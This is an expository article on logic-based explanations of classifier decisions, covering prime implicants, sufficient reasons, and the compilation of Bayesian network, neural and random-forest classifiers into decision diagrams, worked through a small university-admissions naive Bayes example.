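# Logical Explanations of Classifier Decisions and Their Relation to Adversarial Examples

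## Classifiers as logical functions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" or "decline", or patients' test results into "disease" or "no disease". Most classifiers are now trained on data, and people affected by a decision often want to know the reason for it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these decisions. Its best-known tools rely on sampling. LIME, for instance, generates new cases close to the one being explained, records how the classifier treats them, and fits a simpler model to the results. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that such methods offer no guarantee, and gives the example of an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one.

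*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) starts from the observation that any classifier is in essence a function from cases to classes. A neural network multiplies matrices, a Bayesian network computes probabilities and a decision tree follows branches, but each assigns one class to each input. If the inputs take only finitely many values, a logical formula can describe that assignment exactly. Questions about the classifier's decisions then become questions about the formula, whose answers can be proved.

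### Instances, formulas and implicants

The features of a classifier are the properties it takes as input, such as age or blood type. An instance assigns a value to every feature, and the feature space is the set of all instances. Three yes/no features give eight instances, and thirty give more than a billion. The feature space also includes combinations that never occur in the world, such as a six-year-old with twenty years of work experience. The decision function maps each instance to the class the classifier assigns it, regardless of how the classifier is implemented.

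In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compare this function to a truth table with one row per instance, and note that listing all the rows is often infeasible. In their small example, an instance has three binary features, here called x, y and z, and is in class 1 exactly when "(x and y) or z" is true. This one-line formula gives the same information as the full table, which has eight rows, five of them in class 1.

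Numeric features have infinitely many values, but for many classifiers it is easy to reduce them to a finite number, so the scheme still applies. Darwiche gives the example of a decision tree that tests age only against 18 and 40. The tree treats all ages from 18 up to 40 alike, so three intervals can represent every possible age.

A simple literal is a statement that a feature has one particular value, such as "blood type is A". A binary feature has two simple literals, x and not-x. One formula entails another if the second is true at every instance where the first is true. For example, "x and y and not-z" entails "(x and y) or z".

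An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of literals that entails it, so "x and y and not-z" is an implicant of the example formula. The literal not-z is unnecessary, because "x and y" still guarantees class 1 without it. Removing either x or y as well would lose the guarantee, because the remaining literal can be true while the removed one and z are both false. This makes "x and y" a prime implicant, which is an implicant that no longer entails the formula if any literal is removed. The only other prime implicant of this formula is z.

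Checking entailment by hand is practical for eight rows but not for a billion. A SAT solver is a program that finds an assignment making a Boolean formula true or proves that none exists. Given "(x or y) and not-x", it returns x false and y true. If "and not-y" is added, it proves that no assignment works. A solver can also check entailment, because A entails B exactly when "A and not-B" has no satisfying assignment.

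The task is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the size of the problem. One NP-hard problem is splitting a set of numbers, such as 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, into two groups with equal sums. Checking an answer (7 and 3 against 5, 4 and 1) is quick, but the time needed to find one can grow exponentially as more large numbers are added. Satisfiability is also NP-hard. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Marques-Silva points out that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses (a clause is a list of literals joined by "or"). A proof of NP-hardness is therefore of little help in predicting whether a method will work on a given classifier.

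### From probabilities to decisions

A Bayesian network is a compact graphical model of a probability distribution. Its nodes are variables, its arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and each node has a table with the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents. These tables determine the probability of any event the variables describe, such as the probability of a disease given a set of symptoms.

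Users often want a classification rather than an exact probability. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, first presented in 2003, define a Bayesian network classifier by choosing one variable as the class, others as features, and a threshold. The classifier puts an instance in the positive class if the probability of that class, given the feature values, is at least the threshold. In their example, the features are three pregnancy tests and the threshold is 0.9.

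The simplest classifier of this type is naive Bayes, in which arrows run from the class to each feature and nowhere else. The structure amounts to an assumption that, once the class is known, the features carry no further information about one another. This makes the probability easy to compute in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The calculation starts from the log-odds of the class before any evidence and adds one number for each feature value:

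log-odds(class given instance) = prior log-odds + sum of the weights of evidence

The weight of evidence of a feature value is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the positive class to its probability in the negative class. Values more common in the positive class have positive weights and increase the total.

### The admissions classifier

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) illustrates its method on a small naive Bayes classifier for university admission. The classifier has four binary features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and met the expected grade point average (G). The prior probability of admission is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. Each feature has a false positive rate, the probability that it is present in the negative class, and a false negative rate, the probability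 that it is absent in the positive class. The weights below are calculated from these rates using natural logarithms.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.10 | 0.04 | +2.262 | −3.114 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | +1.253 | −0.981 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.981 | −0.348 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.03 | +2.177 | −3.390 |

An applicant who has no work experience but is positive on the other three features has total log-odds of 0.450. This is the sum of the prior log-odds, log(0.30/0.70) = −0.847, the contribution of the missing work experience, log(0.04/0.90) = −3.114, and the contributions of the other features, 1.253, 0.981 and 2.177. The total corresponds to odds of about 1.57 to 1 and a probability of 0.61, so the classifier admits this applicant at a threshold of 0.50. That threshold is equivalent to log-odds of zero, so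 the classifier admits any applicant whose total is not negative.

Computing the same sum for all sixteen instances gives the whole decision function. In the table, + means that a feature is present, and the last column lists which of the conjunctions WG (short for "W and G"), WFE and FEG are true of the applicant.

| W | F | E | G | Probability | Decision | True conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
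| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject | none |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject | none |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject | none |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject | none |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject | none |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject | none |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject | none |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit | FEG |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject | none |
| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit | WG |
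| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject | none |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit | WG |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject | none |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit | WG |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit | WFE |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit | WG, WFE, FEG |

The classifier admits six of the sixteen possible applicants, exactly those who satisfy at least one of the three conjunctions. The formula "WG or WFE or FEG" therefore makes the same decision as the Bayesian network on every instance. It admits anyone who has both work experience and a good GPA, or who is positive on at least three of the four features.

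An applicant with W and G does worst when lacking both F and E. The weights then give log-odds of −0.847 + 2.262 + 2.177 − 0.981 − 0.348, or about 2.26, which is far above zero, so WG is enough. Neither W nor G is enough alone, since the probability is 0.0354 with only W present and 0.0426 with only G. WG is therefore a prime implicant of the decision function. Similar checks show that WFE and FEG are prime implicants too.

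The formula represents only the network's decisions. It does not distinguish an applicant with a probability of 0.5642 from one with a probability of 0.9971, because both receive the same decision. Networks with different parameters can also produce the same formula. For example, raising the prior from 0.30 to 0.50 changes every probability in the table but no decision. The applicant with only F and G comes closest to a changed decision, with a probability that rises from 0.29 to 0.49 but stays below the threshold. An explanation drawn from the formula therefore accounts for the decision but does not show how confident the network was in it.

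### Sufficient reasons

Shih and colleagues define a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of an instance's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. "Minimal" means that no smaller subset of these values guarantees the decision, though a different set with fewer values might.

The applicant who is positive on all four features satisfies all three prime implicants of the formula, so she has three sufficient reasons: WG, WFE and FEG. Given her work experience and GPA, the classifier would have admitted her even if she had failed the exam and applied before. Given her exam, her GPA and the fact that this is her first application, it would have admitted her without any work experience. Each reason is a complete justification, and the definition does not rank them. The applicant with only W and G has a single sufficient reason, WG.

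*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) distinguishes a function's prime implicants from the sufficient reasons for a decision, which are only those prime implicants that the instance satisfies. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason.

Rejections are explained the same way, using the negated formula. Its prime implicants are pairs of absent features: W and F, W and E, W and G, F and G, or E and G. F and E is the only pair not listed, because an applicant who lacks both can still be admitted through WG. An applicant who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has a weak GPA, has one sufficient reason for rejection: the absence of E and G, which leads to rejection regardless of the other two features.

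This definition requires a set of feature values to guarantee the classification. An anchor, the most similar concept among the sampling methods, only has to make the same classification highly likely under some assumed distribution over the remaining features. Shih and colleagues describe anchors as a probabilistic extension of their own notion, which requires the decision to stay the same with probability 1.

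A sufficient reason identifies features that guarantee a decision. Contrastive explanations are minimal sets of features whose change can overturn it. They are related to adversarial examples, which were studied separately in research on the reliability of neural networks. An adversarial example is an instance close to a given one, under a stated distance measure, that the classifier puts in a different class, usually wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) introduced the term for images altered too slightly to change the category of the object in them.

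### Compiling the classifier or querying it

Enumerating every row is feasible for sixteen rows but not for a real classifier. Marques-Silva traces the current field to two research teams that worked independently on better methods.

Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiles the classifier: it converts the decision function once into a symbolic structure, typically a decision diagram (a graph that tests features in a fixed order and ends in a class), and then reads explanations off it. Chan and Darwiche converted naive Bayes classifiers this way. Shih and colleagues extended the method to a wider class of Bayesian networks and defined the explanations, which they named PI-explanations after prime implicants. Darwiche and Hirth later renamed them sufficient reasons.

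In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva instead encode the trained model as a set of constraints and ask a solver a series of entailment questions, without building a representation of the whole decision function. The method needs only an encoding of the model and a solver that can handle it, and they demonstrated it on neural networks. They call the result an "abductive explanation", or AXp. Abduction is inference from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it; here the observation is the prediction and the hypotheses are the feature values. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva confirm in their 2026 paper that AXp, PI-explanation and sufficient reason are names for the same thing.

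Ignatiev and his co-authors raised two objections to compilation in 2018: the compiled structure can be exponentially large in the worst case, and the existing method applied only to Bayesian network classifiers. The second objection is now much weaker, since Darwiche and Hirth cited compilers for some types of neural networks two years later. The first still holds, and Shih and colleagues themselves proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into a decision diagram is NP-hard.

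Solvers also face a hard problem, since computing an abductive explanation is NP-hard in general, but the difficulty depends heavily on the model. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) notes this general hardness and reports that, for linear models, an algorithm can find even the shortest explanation in log-linear time, only slightly more than proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes is linear once the calculation is in log-odds, and Marques-Silva lists it among the classifiers for which finding one explanation is tractable. So for a large version of the admissions classifier, explaining one applicant's result would take little computation, while compiling the whole function could take a great deal. Unlike a single explanation, the compiled function represents every decision the classifier can make and can be used for any number of later questions.

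## Compiling a Bayesian network classifier into a decision diagram

To classify an instance with a decision diagram, one starts at the top node, which tests the first feature, and follows the edges for the instance's values until reaching a class. The simplest diagram is a full tree. For the admissions classifier, with the features in the order W, F, E, G, the tree has 15 nodes: one for W, two for F, four for E and eight for G. For thirty binary features it has more than a billion, so compilation is useful only if branches of the tree can share nodes. Chan and Darwiche's 2003 method finds branches that can share a node without examining every instance below them.

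### Merging sub-classifiers

Suppose the diagram tests W first and the applicant has work experience. The log-odds of admission rise from −0.847 to about 1.41. The decision now depends only on F, E and G. It follows another naive Bayes classifier, which has the same weights and threshold but prior log-odds of 1.41. Darwiche uses the term "sub-classifier" for what remains after some features have known values.

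A partial instance gives values to some features and leaves the rest open. If two partial instances cover the same features, their sub-classifiers have the same weights and differ only in their priors. A small difference in the prior often changes no decision, and then one node can represent both partial instances.

The equivalence interval gives "small" an exact meaning. It is the range of prior log-odds over which a classifier's decision on each instance stays the same. At the last step in the admissions order, only G is left to test. A good GPA adds 2.177 to the log-odds and a weak one subtracts 3.390. If the log-odds before this test are at least 3.390, the classifier admits the applicant either way, and if they are below −2.177, it rejects the applicant either way. From −2.177 up to 3.390, it admits exactly the applicants with a good GPA. The table shows the eight partial instances that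 can precede the test of G.

| W | F | E | Log-odds before G | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 3.65 | admit |
| + | + | − | 2.32 | depends on G |
| + | − | + | 1.41 | depends on G |
| + | − | − | 0.09 | depends on G |
| − | + | + | −1.73 | depends on G |
| − | + | − | −3.06 | reject |
| − | − | + | −3.96 | reject |
| − | − | − | −5.29 | reject |

Four partial instances have log-odds ranging from −1.73 to 2.32 but fall in the same interval, so they can share a single G node.

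Intervals higher in the diagram are computed from the ones below. Suppose a node tests E, admits applicants who passed the exam and sends the others on to G. Passing adds 0.981 to the log-odds, which must then be at least 3.390, so they must be at least 2.409 before the test. Failing subtracts 0.348, and the result must lie between −2.177 and 3.390, so the log-odds before the test must lie between −1.829 and 3.738. Both conditions hold from 2.409 up to 3.738. Applicants with W and F reach E with log-odds of 2.67, which is inside this interval.

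The algorithm explores the tree depth first and stores each finished node with its interval, using a separate store for each depth. When it reaches a new partial instance, it computes the log-odds and looks for a stored interval that contains them. If it finds one, it links to the existing node and skips the subtree below the new instance. Otherwise it builds a new node.

For the admissions classifier, this produces 10 test nodes: one for W, two for F, four for E and three for G. Some of these tests make no difference. For example, one of the G nodes leads to admission whatever the value of G, and applicants with W but not F go to the same G node whether or not they passed the exam. An optional last step deletes such nodes, which leaves six.

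| Node | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| W | go to F1 | go to F2 |
| F1 (has W) | go to E1 | go to G |
| F2 (lacks W) | go to E2 | reject |
| E1 (has W and F) | admit | go to G |
| E2 (has F, lacks W) | go to G | reject |
| G | admit | reject |

Chan and Darwiche left the deletion step out of their published algorithm because it shrank most of their diagrams by less than 5%. The reduction is much larger here only because the example is small.

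The interval at the top node shows how far the original prior can move before any decision changes. For the admissions classifier, it runs from −1.105 to 0.032 in log-odds, or from about 0.249 to 0.508 in probability. Raising the prior to 0.50 therefore changed no decision, but raising it to 0.51 would. In the pregnancy-test example, the prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, and any value from 0.684 up to 0.970 gives the same classifier. A modeller who is unsure of a prior can use this interval to check whether the uncertainty could change any decision.

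### Bounds on size, and a proof of hardness

The number of nodes at each depth has two upper limits. After k binary features there are only 2^k partial instances, so there are at most 2^k nodes. The remaining n − k features have 2^(n−k) possible combinations of values. As the prior rises, these combinations cross the threshold one or more at a time, so changing the prior can produce at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different sub-classifiers. The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram, and the second is tighter near the bottom.

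For four features, taking the smaller limit at each depth gives a bound of 1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12 nodes, including the two end nodes "admit" and "reject". The admissions diagram reaches this bound before the deletion step. In general, if each of n features has at most b values, the diagram has on the order of b^(n/2) nodes and takes on the order of n·b^(n/2) steps to build. This is still exponential, but halving the exponent makes the diagram much smaller than a list of all instances. For thirty binary features, the bound is 98,317 nodes, compared with more than a billion instances.

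Measured sizes were smaller still. On random classifiers with 30 binary features, Chan and Darwiche obtained diagrams averaging about 66,000 nodes with a random feature order and about 50,000 with the features ordered by how strongly they affect the log-odds. A classifier learned from mushroom data had 22 features, many with more than two values, and about 10^14 possible instances. Its best diagram had 43,638 nodes. Many of the probabilities in that network are 0 or 1, so one feature value can determine the decision early. The worst feature order they tried gave a diagram at most about twice the size of the best. A diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds to build on a 2003 computer.

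The bound is weaker for latent-tree classifiers, which have the class at the root of a tree, the features at its leaves and unobserved variables in between. Features below the same unobserved variable are related, so an algorithm has to test the whole group before it can compare sub-classifiers by their priors. Shih and colleagues' 2018 algorithm always takes the smallest available group, which contains at most half of the remaining features. The worst case occurs halfway through, when there may already be b^(n/2) nodes and the next group has n/4 features. Expanding that group multiplies the number of nodes by b^(n/4), which gives a bound of b^(3n/4). For forty binary features, this is about a billion nodes, compared with about a million for naive Bayes.

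No method is likely to remove the exponential growth entirely. The NP-hardness proof by Shih and colleagues shows that a fast compiler could solve the number-splitting problem described earlier. In the proof, each number a has its own binary feature, with weight a if present and −a if absent, as happens when a test has equal false positive and false negative rates. The prior is 0.50, so its log-odds are zero. The log-odds of an instance are then the sum of the numbers whose features are present minus the sum of the rest, and they equal zero exactly when the instance splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums.

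Flipping every feature of an instance reverses the sign of its log-odds, so half of all instances lie above zero if no even split exists, and fewer than half do if one exists. For example, the numbers 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 give 32 instances. Two of them have log-odds of zero (7 and 3 present, or 5, 4 and 1 present), so 15 instances lie above zero instead of 16. If the classifier's threshold admits only instances strictly above zero, counting the positive instances is enough to tell whether an even split exists. Counting them in a decision diagram takes time proportional to the diagram's size. A compiler that always ran in polynomial time would therefore make it possible to solve the splitting problem, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

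### Networks with related features

In naive Bayes, one number, the log-odds of the class, summarizes everything the observed features imply about the decision. This is not true of Bayesian networks in general. For instance, two symptoms of a faulty printer may share a hidden cause, so observing one changes the probability of the other even when the class is known. Two partial instances can have the same log-odds for the class but leave different sub-classifiers, because they imply different probabilities for the hidden cause.

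Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, extend the merging idea to these networks. Their algorithm arranges the features in blocks. Between one block and the next there must be a variable H that separates them: given the value of H, the later features carry no information about the class or the earlier features. Write u for the values observed so far, v for the values still open and t for the threshold. The classifier then puts the instance in the positive class when

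sum over the values h of H of [P(class and h given u) − t × P(h given u)] × P(v given h) ≥ 0.

If H is binary, the sum has two terms, and the observed features affect only the two coefficients in square brackets. If the coefficients have the same sign, they determine the decision, and if their signs differ, the decision depends on their ratio. The algorithm uses an interval of values for this ratio in the same way that it uses the interval of prior log-odds in naive Bayes. It merges partial instances whose ratios fall in the same interval and whose coefficients have the same sign pattern.

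The algorithm merges only between blocks. Inside a block it builds a full tree, so a large block takes a lot of computation even when the final diagram is small. Shih's master's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), gives the proofs and detailed measurements, including several such cases. For the printer-diagnosis network win95pts, some choices of the class variable put 15 of the 16 features in one block. On a network called emdec6g, increasing the number of features from 27 to 30 added 11 features to the largest block and made compilation about a hundred times slower, while increasing it from 30 to 33 added only two and roughly doubled the time.

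The structure of the network affects compilation time in another way, because the algorithm must compute probabilities in the network before it can compare sub-classifiers, and this becomes harder as the variables become more densely connected. A threshold that puts nearly every instance in the same class tends to give a small diagram and a short compilation, while one that divides the instances more evenly usually makes compilation harder. The number of features a compiler can handle therefore means little unless the network and threshold are also reported.

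### Feature trees

Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, replace the sequence of blocks with a tree. They start from a jointree, which standard algorithms for Bayesian networks already use. A jointree groups the network's variables into overlapping clusters and connects the clusters in a tree. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters form the separator of the edge between them. Given the values in the separator, the variables found only on one side of the edge are independent of those found only on the other. A feature tree is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class and all the features.

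As the algorithm moves through this tree, it assigns values to features and checks at suitable edges whether they already settle the decision. Let u be the values assigned so far, and v the values of the features beyond the edge. For two classes i and j and each state s of the separator, the algorithm computes the difference

D(s) = P(class i, u, s) − P(class j, u, s).

The difference between the two classes on the complete instance is then the sum of D(s) × P(v given s) over all states s. The features beyond the edge affect only the factors P(v given s), which are never negative. If no D(s) is above zero, class i cannot score higher than class j whatever the remaining features are, so the algorithm can rule out class i. If every D(s) is positive for every other class j, the classifier chooses class i.

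Suppose a separator has two states, and the joint probabilities are 0.12 and 0.20 for class i and 0.05 and 0.08 for class j. The differences are 0.07 and 0.12, so class i beats class j regardless of what lies beyond the edge. If the second probability for class i were 0.06, the differences would be 0.07 and −0.02, and the algorithm would have to continue. The test can miss some decisions that are already settled, since a sum of terms with mixed signs may still be positive for every possible v. A miss makes the algorithm slower but does not make the result wrong.

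The check applies only when the separator contains neither the class nor a feature. In naive Bayes, the class separates the features, so the check never applies and Chan and Darwiche's method remains the better choice. The new algorithm is for networks with hidden variables between the class and the features.

Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm also handles more than two classes, which the block algorithm does not. With several classes, an instance belongs to the most probable one, and each class has a class formula that is true of exactly the instances in that class. In 2003, Chan and Darwiche sketched a multi-class extension for naive Bayes, in which the equivalence interval becomes a region with one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Zhang and Darwiche's algorithm instead compares the classes in pairs. For each class, it builds a circuit that is true of the instances on which some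 other class is at least as probable, then negates the circuit to get the class formula.

This detour gives the circuit a useful form. Each time the algorithm joins two parts with "and", one part concerns features already assigned and the other concerns features further along, so the parts have no variable in common. Negation turns "and" into "or". The result is OR-decomposable, meaning that the parts of every "or" have no variables in common. The admissions formula "WG or WFE or FEG" lacks this property, because W and G each occur in more than one part. An equivalent formula has it:

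(W or F) and (W or E) and (W or G) and (F or G) and (E or G).

Five pairs of features guarantee rejection when both features in a pair are absent, so an applicant is admitted exactly when they have at least one feature from each pair. The complete reason for a decision is the weakest condition, built from the instance's own feature values, that guarantees the decision. If a circuit is OR-decomposable, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Ordinary decision diagrams convert easily into OR-decomposable circuits of the same size, so the improvement over the block algorithm is mainly in speed and the number of classes.

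The feature-tree algorithm is much faster than the block algorithm. Zhang and Darwiche ran both on 554 problems drawn from five networks, with 13 to 30 features each and a limit of four hours per problem. The block algorithm finished 166 and the feature-tree algorithm finished 492. They also give figures for four problems with 22 binary features from andes, a 223-variable network for assessing students.

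| Class variable | Nodes, feature tree | Nodes, blocks | Time, feature tree (s) | Time, blocks (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK | 5 | 47 | 12 | 11,708 |
| CNBG | 2,453 | 2,893 | 30 | 24,374 |
| VKE | 1,725 | 2,107 | 262 | 27,495 |
| MDA | 2,894 | 5,454 | 1,936 | 26,614 |

The times for the block algorithm are identical to those in Shih's thesis, so they were probably measured on a different computer and the ratios are only approximate. The comparison over 554 problems does not have this problem. The compiled diagram can be compact. For CNBG, 2,453 nodes represent a class of 1,719,892 instances, out of about 4.2 million possible ones.

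The worst-case time is still exponential, but the exponent is smaller than for brute force. For andes with all 22 features, it falls from 40 to an average of 27.7, which for binary variables is a reduction by a factor of about 5,000. Even so, 62 of the 554 benchmark problems were unfinished after four hours. The two networks with the most possible features, 60 and 117, were tested only on samples of 27 to 30 features. General Bayesian network classifiers with about thirty features can thus be compiled in many cases, but these results do not extend to classifiers with hundreds.

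### Neurons with integer weights

A neuron with a step activation outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A naive Bayes classifier with binary features does the same with its weights of evidence, so merging also works for neurons, especially if the weights are integers.

The admissions classifier can be put in this form. Rounding its prior log-odds and all its weights to the nearest integer happens to leave all sixteen decisions unchanged. After rearrangement, the rule is to admit an applicant if

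5W + 2F + E + 5G ≥ 8,

where each letter counts as 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. WG scores 10, while WFE and FEG score exactly 8. The best-scoring rejected applicants, those with only W and F or only F and G, score 7.

With integer weights, different partial instances often have exactly the same running total. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 13 in this example. A running total can take at most S + 1 values, so the diagram needs at most S + 1 nodes for each feature, and its size and the time to build it grow in proportion to n × S. Weijia Shi and co-authors published this result for neurons in 2020. A neuron with 100 inputs and weights between −1,000 and 1,000 needs at most about ten million nodes, whereas the general bound of 2^(n/2) allows about 10^15.

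This is consistent with the hardness proof because the splitting problem is hard only when the numbers are large. An integer with d digits can be nearly 10^d, so S can grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Rounding the weights keeps S small but may change some decisions. If the original and rounded classifiers are both small enough to compile in the same feature order, comparing their diagrams shows whether any decision has changed, in time proportional to the diagrams' combined size.

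A whole neural network is harder to compile than a single neuron. Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or" can produce one whose size is the product of theirs, and a network combines many neurons over several layers. Shih avoids some of this growth by compiling a binarized neural network, one whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, only for inputs close to a chosen one. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the diagram. A SAT solver then searches for a nearby input on which the diagram and the network give different outputs, and the algorithm uses that input to correct the diagram. This repeats until the solver proves that no such input is left. The diagram is then exact for that neighbourhood, but has no guarantee of being correct further away. One experiment used black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels and covered all changes to at most six pixels, about 380 billion images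 around each original.

### Random forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each vote for a class, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. Extracting a class formula from one tree is easy, but representing the vote is hard because 100 trees have too many possible majorities to list.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) uses a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that sorts any list of inputs from largest to smallest. Each comparator takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. For truth values, the larger is "A or B" and the smaller is "A and B", so comparators can process formulas as well as numbers. If the inputs are the trees' formulas for one class, the k-th output is a formula that is true exactly when at least k trees vote for that class. With two classes and eight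 trees, the fourth output is the forest's formula for that class, with ties counted in favour of the class.

With three or more classes, whether a class wins can depend on how the remaining votes are split. Four votes out of ten are enough if two other classes get three each, but not if one of them gets five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare the classes in pairs. To compare class i with class j in a forest of n trees, they feed the network the n formulas for "this tree votes for i" and the n formulas for "this tree does not vote for j". At least n of these 2n formulas are true exactly when i has at least as many votes as j. Joining the results for all other classes j with "and" gives the formula for class i.

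This construction is fast, taking at most 7.11 seconds for each of the 19 forests in the main comparison, which had 15 to 100 trees. With 1,000 trees, the hardest case took 324 seconds and produced about 3.8 million nodes. But the circuits do not support computing complete reasons in linear time, because the same features occur throughout the trees and therefore appear on both sides of many "or" gates.

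To obtain circuits that do, Ji and Darwiche represent each tree's vote as a decision graph and have every comparator build new graphs instead of adding a gate. The graphs may test a feature more than once on a path, provided each test concerns only values still possible at that point. The table gives average sizes and times per class for three of the data sets.

| Data set | Features | Trees | Nodes, basic circuit | Time (s) | Nodes, tractable circuit | Time (s) |
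|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 2,355 | 0.1 | 39 | 1.1 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |

The number of trees in a forest is a poor guide to the size of the compiled graph. The threeOf9 forest has 100 trees and 2,830 nodes, yet its decisions fit in a graph of 39 nodes, while 25 trees on the wine data need more than two and a half million. Numeric features are one likely source of growth, because each new threshold tested by a tree creates another interval of values, so adding trees also enlarges the feature space. Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on the computation needed to combine their graphs. The forests they compiled had trees of depth four at most, and for some data sets they used as few as nine trees.

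## Extracting explanations from a compiled classifier

The six-node diagram for the admissions classifier reproduces all sixteen decisions, but explaining one of them requires further computation on the diagram. Shih and colleagues proposed two kinds of explanation, sufficient reasons and minimum-cardinality explanations. A minimum-cardinality explanation of an admission is a smallest set of the applicant's positive features that would still have led to admission if all the others had been absent.

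### Minimum-cardinality explanations

A minimum-cardinality explanation of a positive decision is an instance that the classifier also labels positive. It has as few present features as possible, all of which are present in the original instance. For a negative decision, the explanation is an instance that the classifier also labels negative, with as few absent features as possible, all of which are absent in the original instance.

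The applicant who is positive on all four features has three sufficient reasons: WG, WFE and FEG. Only WG matches her single minimum-cardinality explanation, which is the applicant positive on only W and G, because the other two reasons each require three positive features.

Another difference is that a minimum-cardinality explanation sets all the remaining features to absent, while a sufficient reason allows them to take any value. This doesn't matter for the admissions classifier because it is monotone, meaning that turning an absent feature into a present one never changes an admission into a rejection. If W and G are enough for admission when F and E are absent, they are also enough when either or both are present.

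Shih and colleagues prove that, for monotone classifiers, minimum-cardinality explanations coincide with the shortest sufficient reasons. For a positive decision, a sufficient reason contains only present features, because making an absent feature present cannot reverse the decision. Setting all other features to absent therefore gives a positive instance with exactly those features present. Conversely, the present features of a minimum-cardinality explanation guarantee the decision, because adding more cannot reverse it. The smallest sets of both kinds are therefore the same.

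The argument fails without monotonicity. Suppose a classifier admits anyone who has work experience (W) or is not a first-time applicant (F), so its formula is "W or not-F". An applicant with W and without F has a minimum-cardinality explanation with no present features, because she would still be admitted without W. But an empty set of features does not guarantee admission, since the classifier rejects a first-time applicant without work experience. The explanation depends on F staying absent, which a count of present features does not show. Her two sufficient reasons are W alone and not-F alone.

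Minimum-cardinality explanations take little computation on a decision diagram. For the applicant with all four features, the algorithm works upwards from the end nodes and finds the smallest number of present features that leads from each node to admission. This number is one for the G node. It is also one for F1, the node for applicants with work experience, because its "absent" edge leads to G. For F2, the node for applicants without work experience, it is three. At the top node, the minimum is two if W is present and three if W is absent. A second pass removes every edge that does not achieve the minimum, which leaves one path, where W is present, F is absent and G is present. E is not on this path, so it is set to absent.

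If the applicant lacks some features, the algorithm first redirects those features' "present" edges to "reject". For a rejection, it swaps the two end nodes and counts absent features instead. All these steps take time linear in the size of the diagram.

### Prime implicants from a diagram

Finding sufficient reasons takes more work. Shih and colleagues adapted a recursive method that Olivier Coudert and Jean Christophe Madre developed in the early 1990s for circuit design and fault analysis. The method picks a feature X and sorts the prime implicants of a function by whether they omit X, contain X or contain not-X.

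A prime implicant that omits X must guarantee the class whether X is true or false. It is therefore a prime implicant of the conjunction of the function's two branches, the formulas with X set to true and to false. A prime implicant that contains X consists of X and a prime implicant of the true branch. The method discards any candidate of this form if removing X leaves one of the prime implicants that omit X, because X is then unnecessary. It handles prime implicants that contain not-X in the same way, using the false branch.

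For the admissions formula, splitting on W gives "G or FE" if W is present and FEG if it is absent. The conjunction of the two branches is FEG, so FEG is a prime implicant without W. The "present" branch has the prime implicants G and FE, which become WG and WFE. The "absent" branch has only FEG, which the method discards because it has already been found as a prime implicant without W. This leaves FEG, WG and WFE, the three prime implicants found earlier by enumeration.

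To explain a single instance, the algorithm needs only the prime implicants that the instance satisfies, so it can skip the group containing not-X if the instance has X, and the group containing X otherwise. Shih and colleagues compared this version with one that computes all prime implicants first. Both store their results as diagrams in which each feature can be present, absent or omitted. The table gives averages over 50 instances.

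| Data set | Features | Nodes, all prime implicants | Nodes, one instance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| votes | 16 | 2,144 | 139 | 1.99 |
| spect | 22 | 3,130 | 437 | 2.27 |
| msnbc | 16 | 5,086 | 446 | 2.56 |
| nltcs | 15 | 432 | 111 | 1.39 |

The diagrams shrink by a factor of about 4 to 15. The gain in speed matters less because both versions took less than a tenth of a second per instance.

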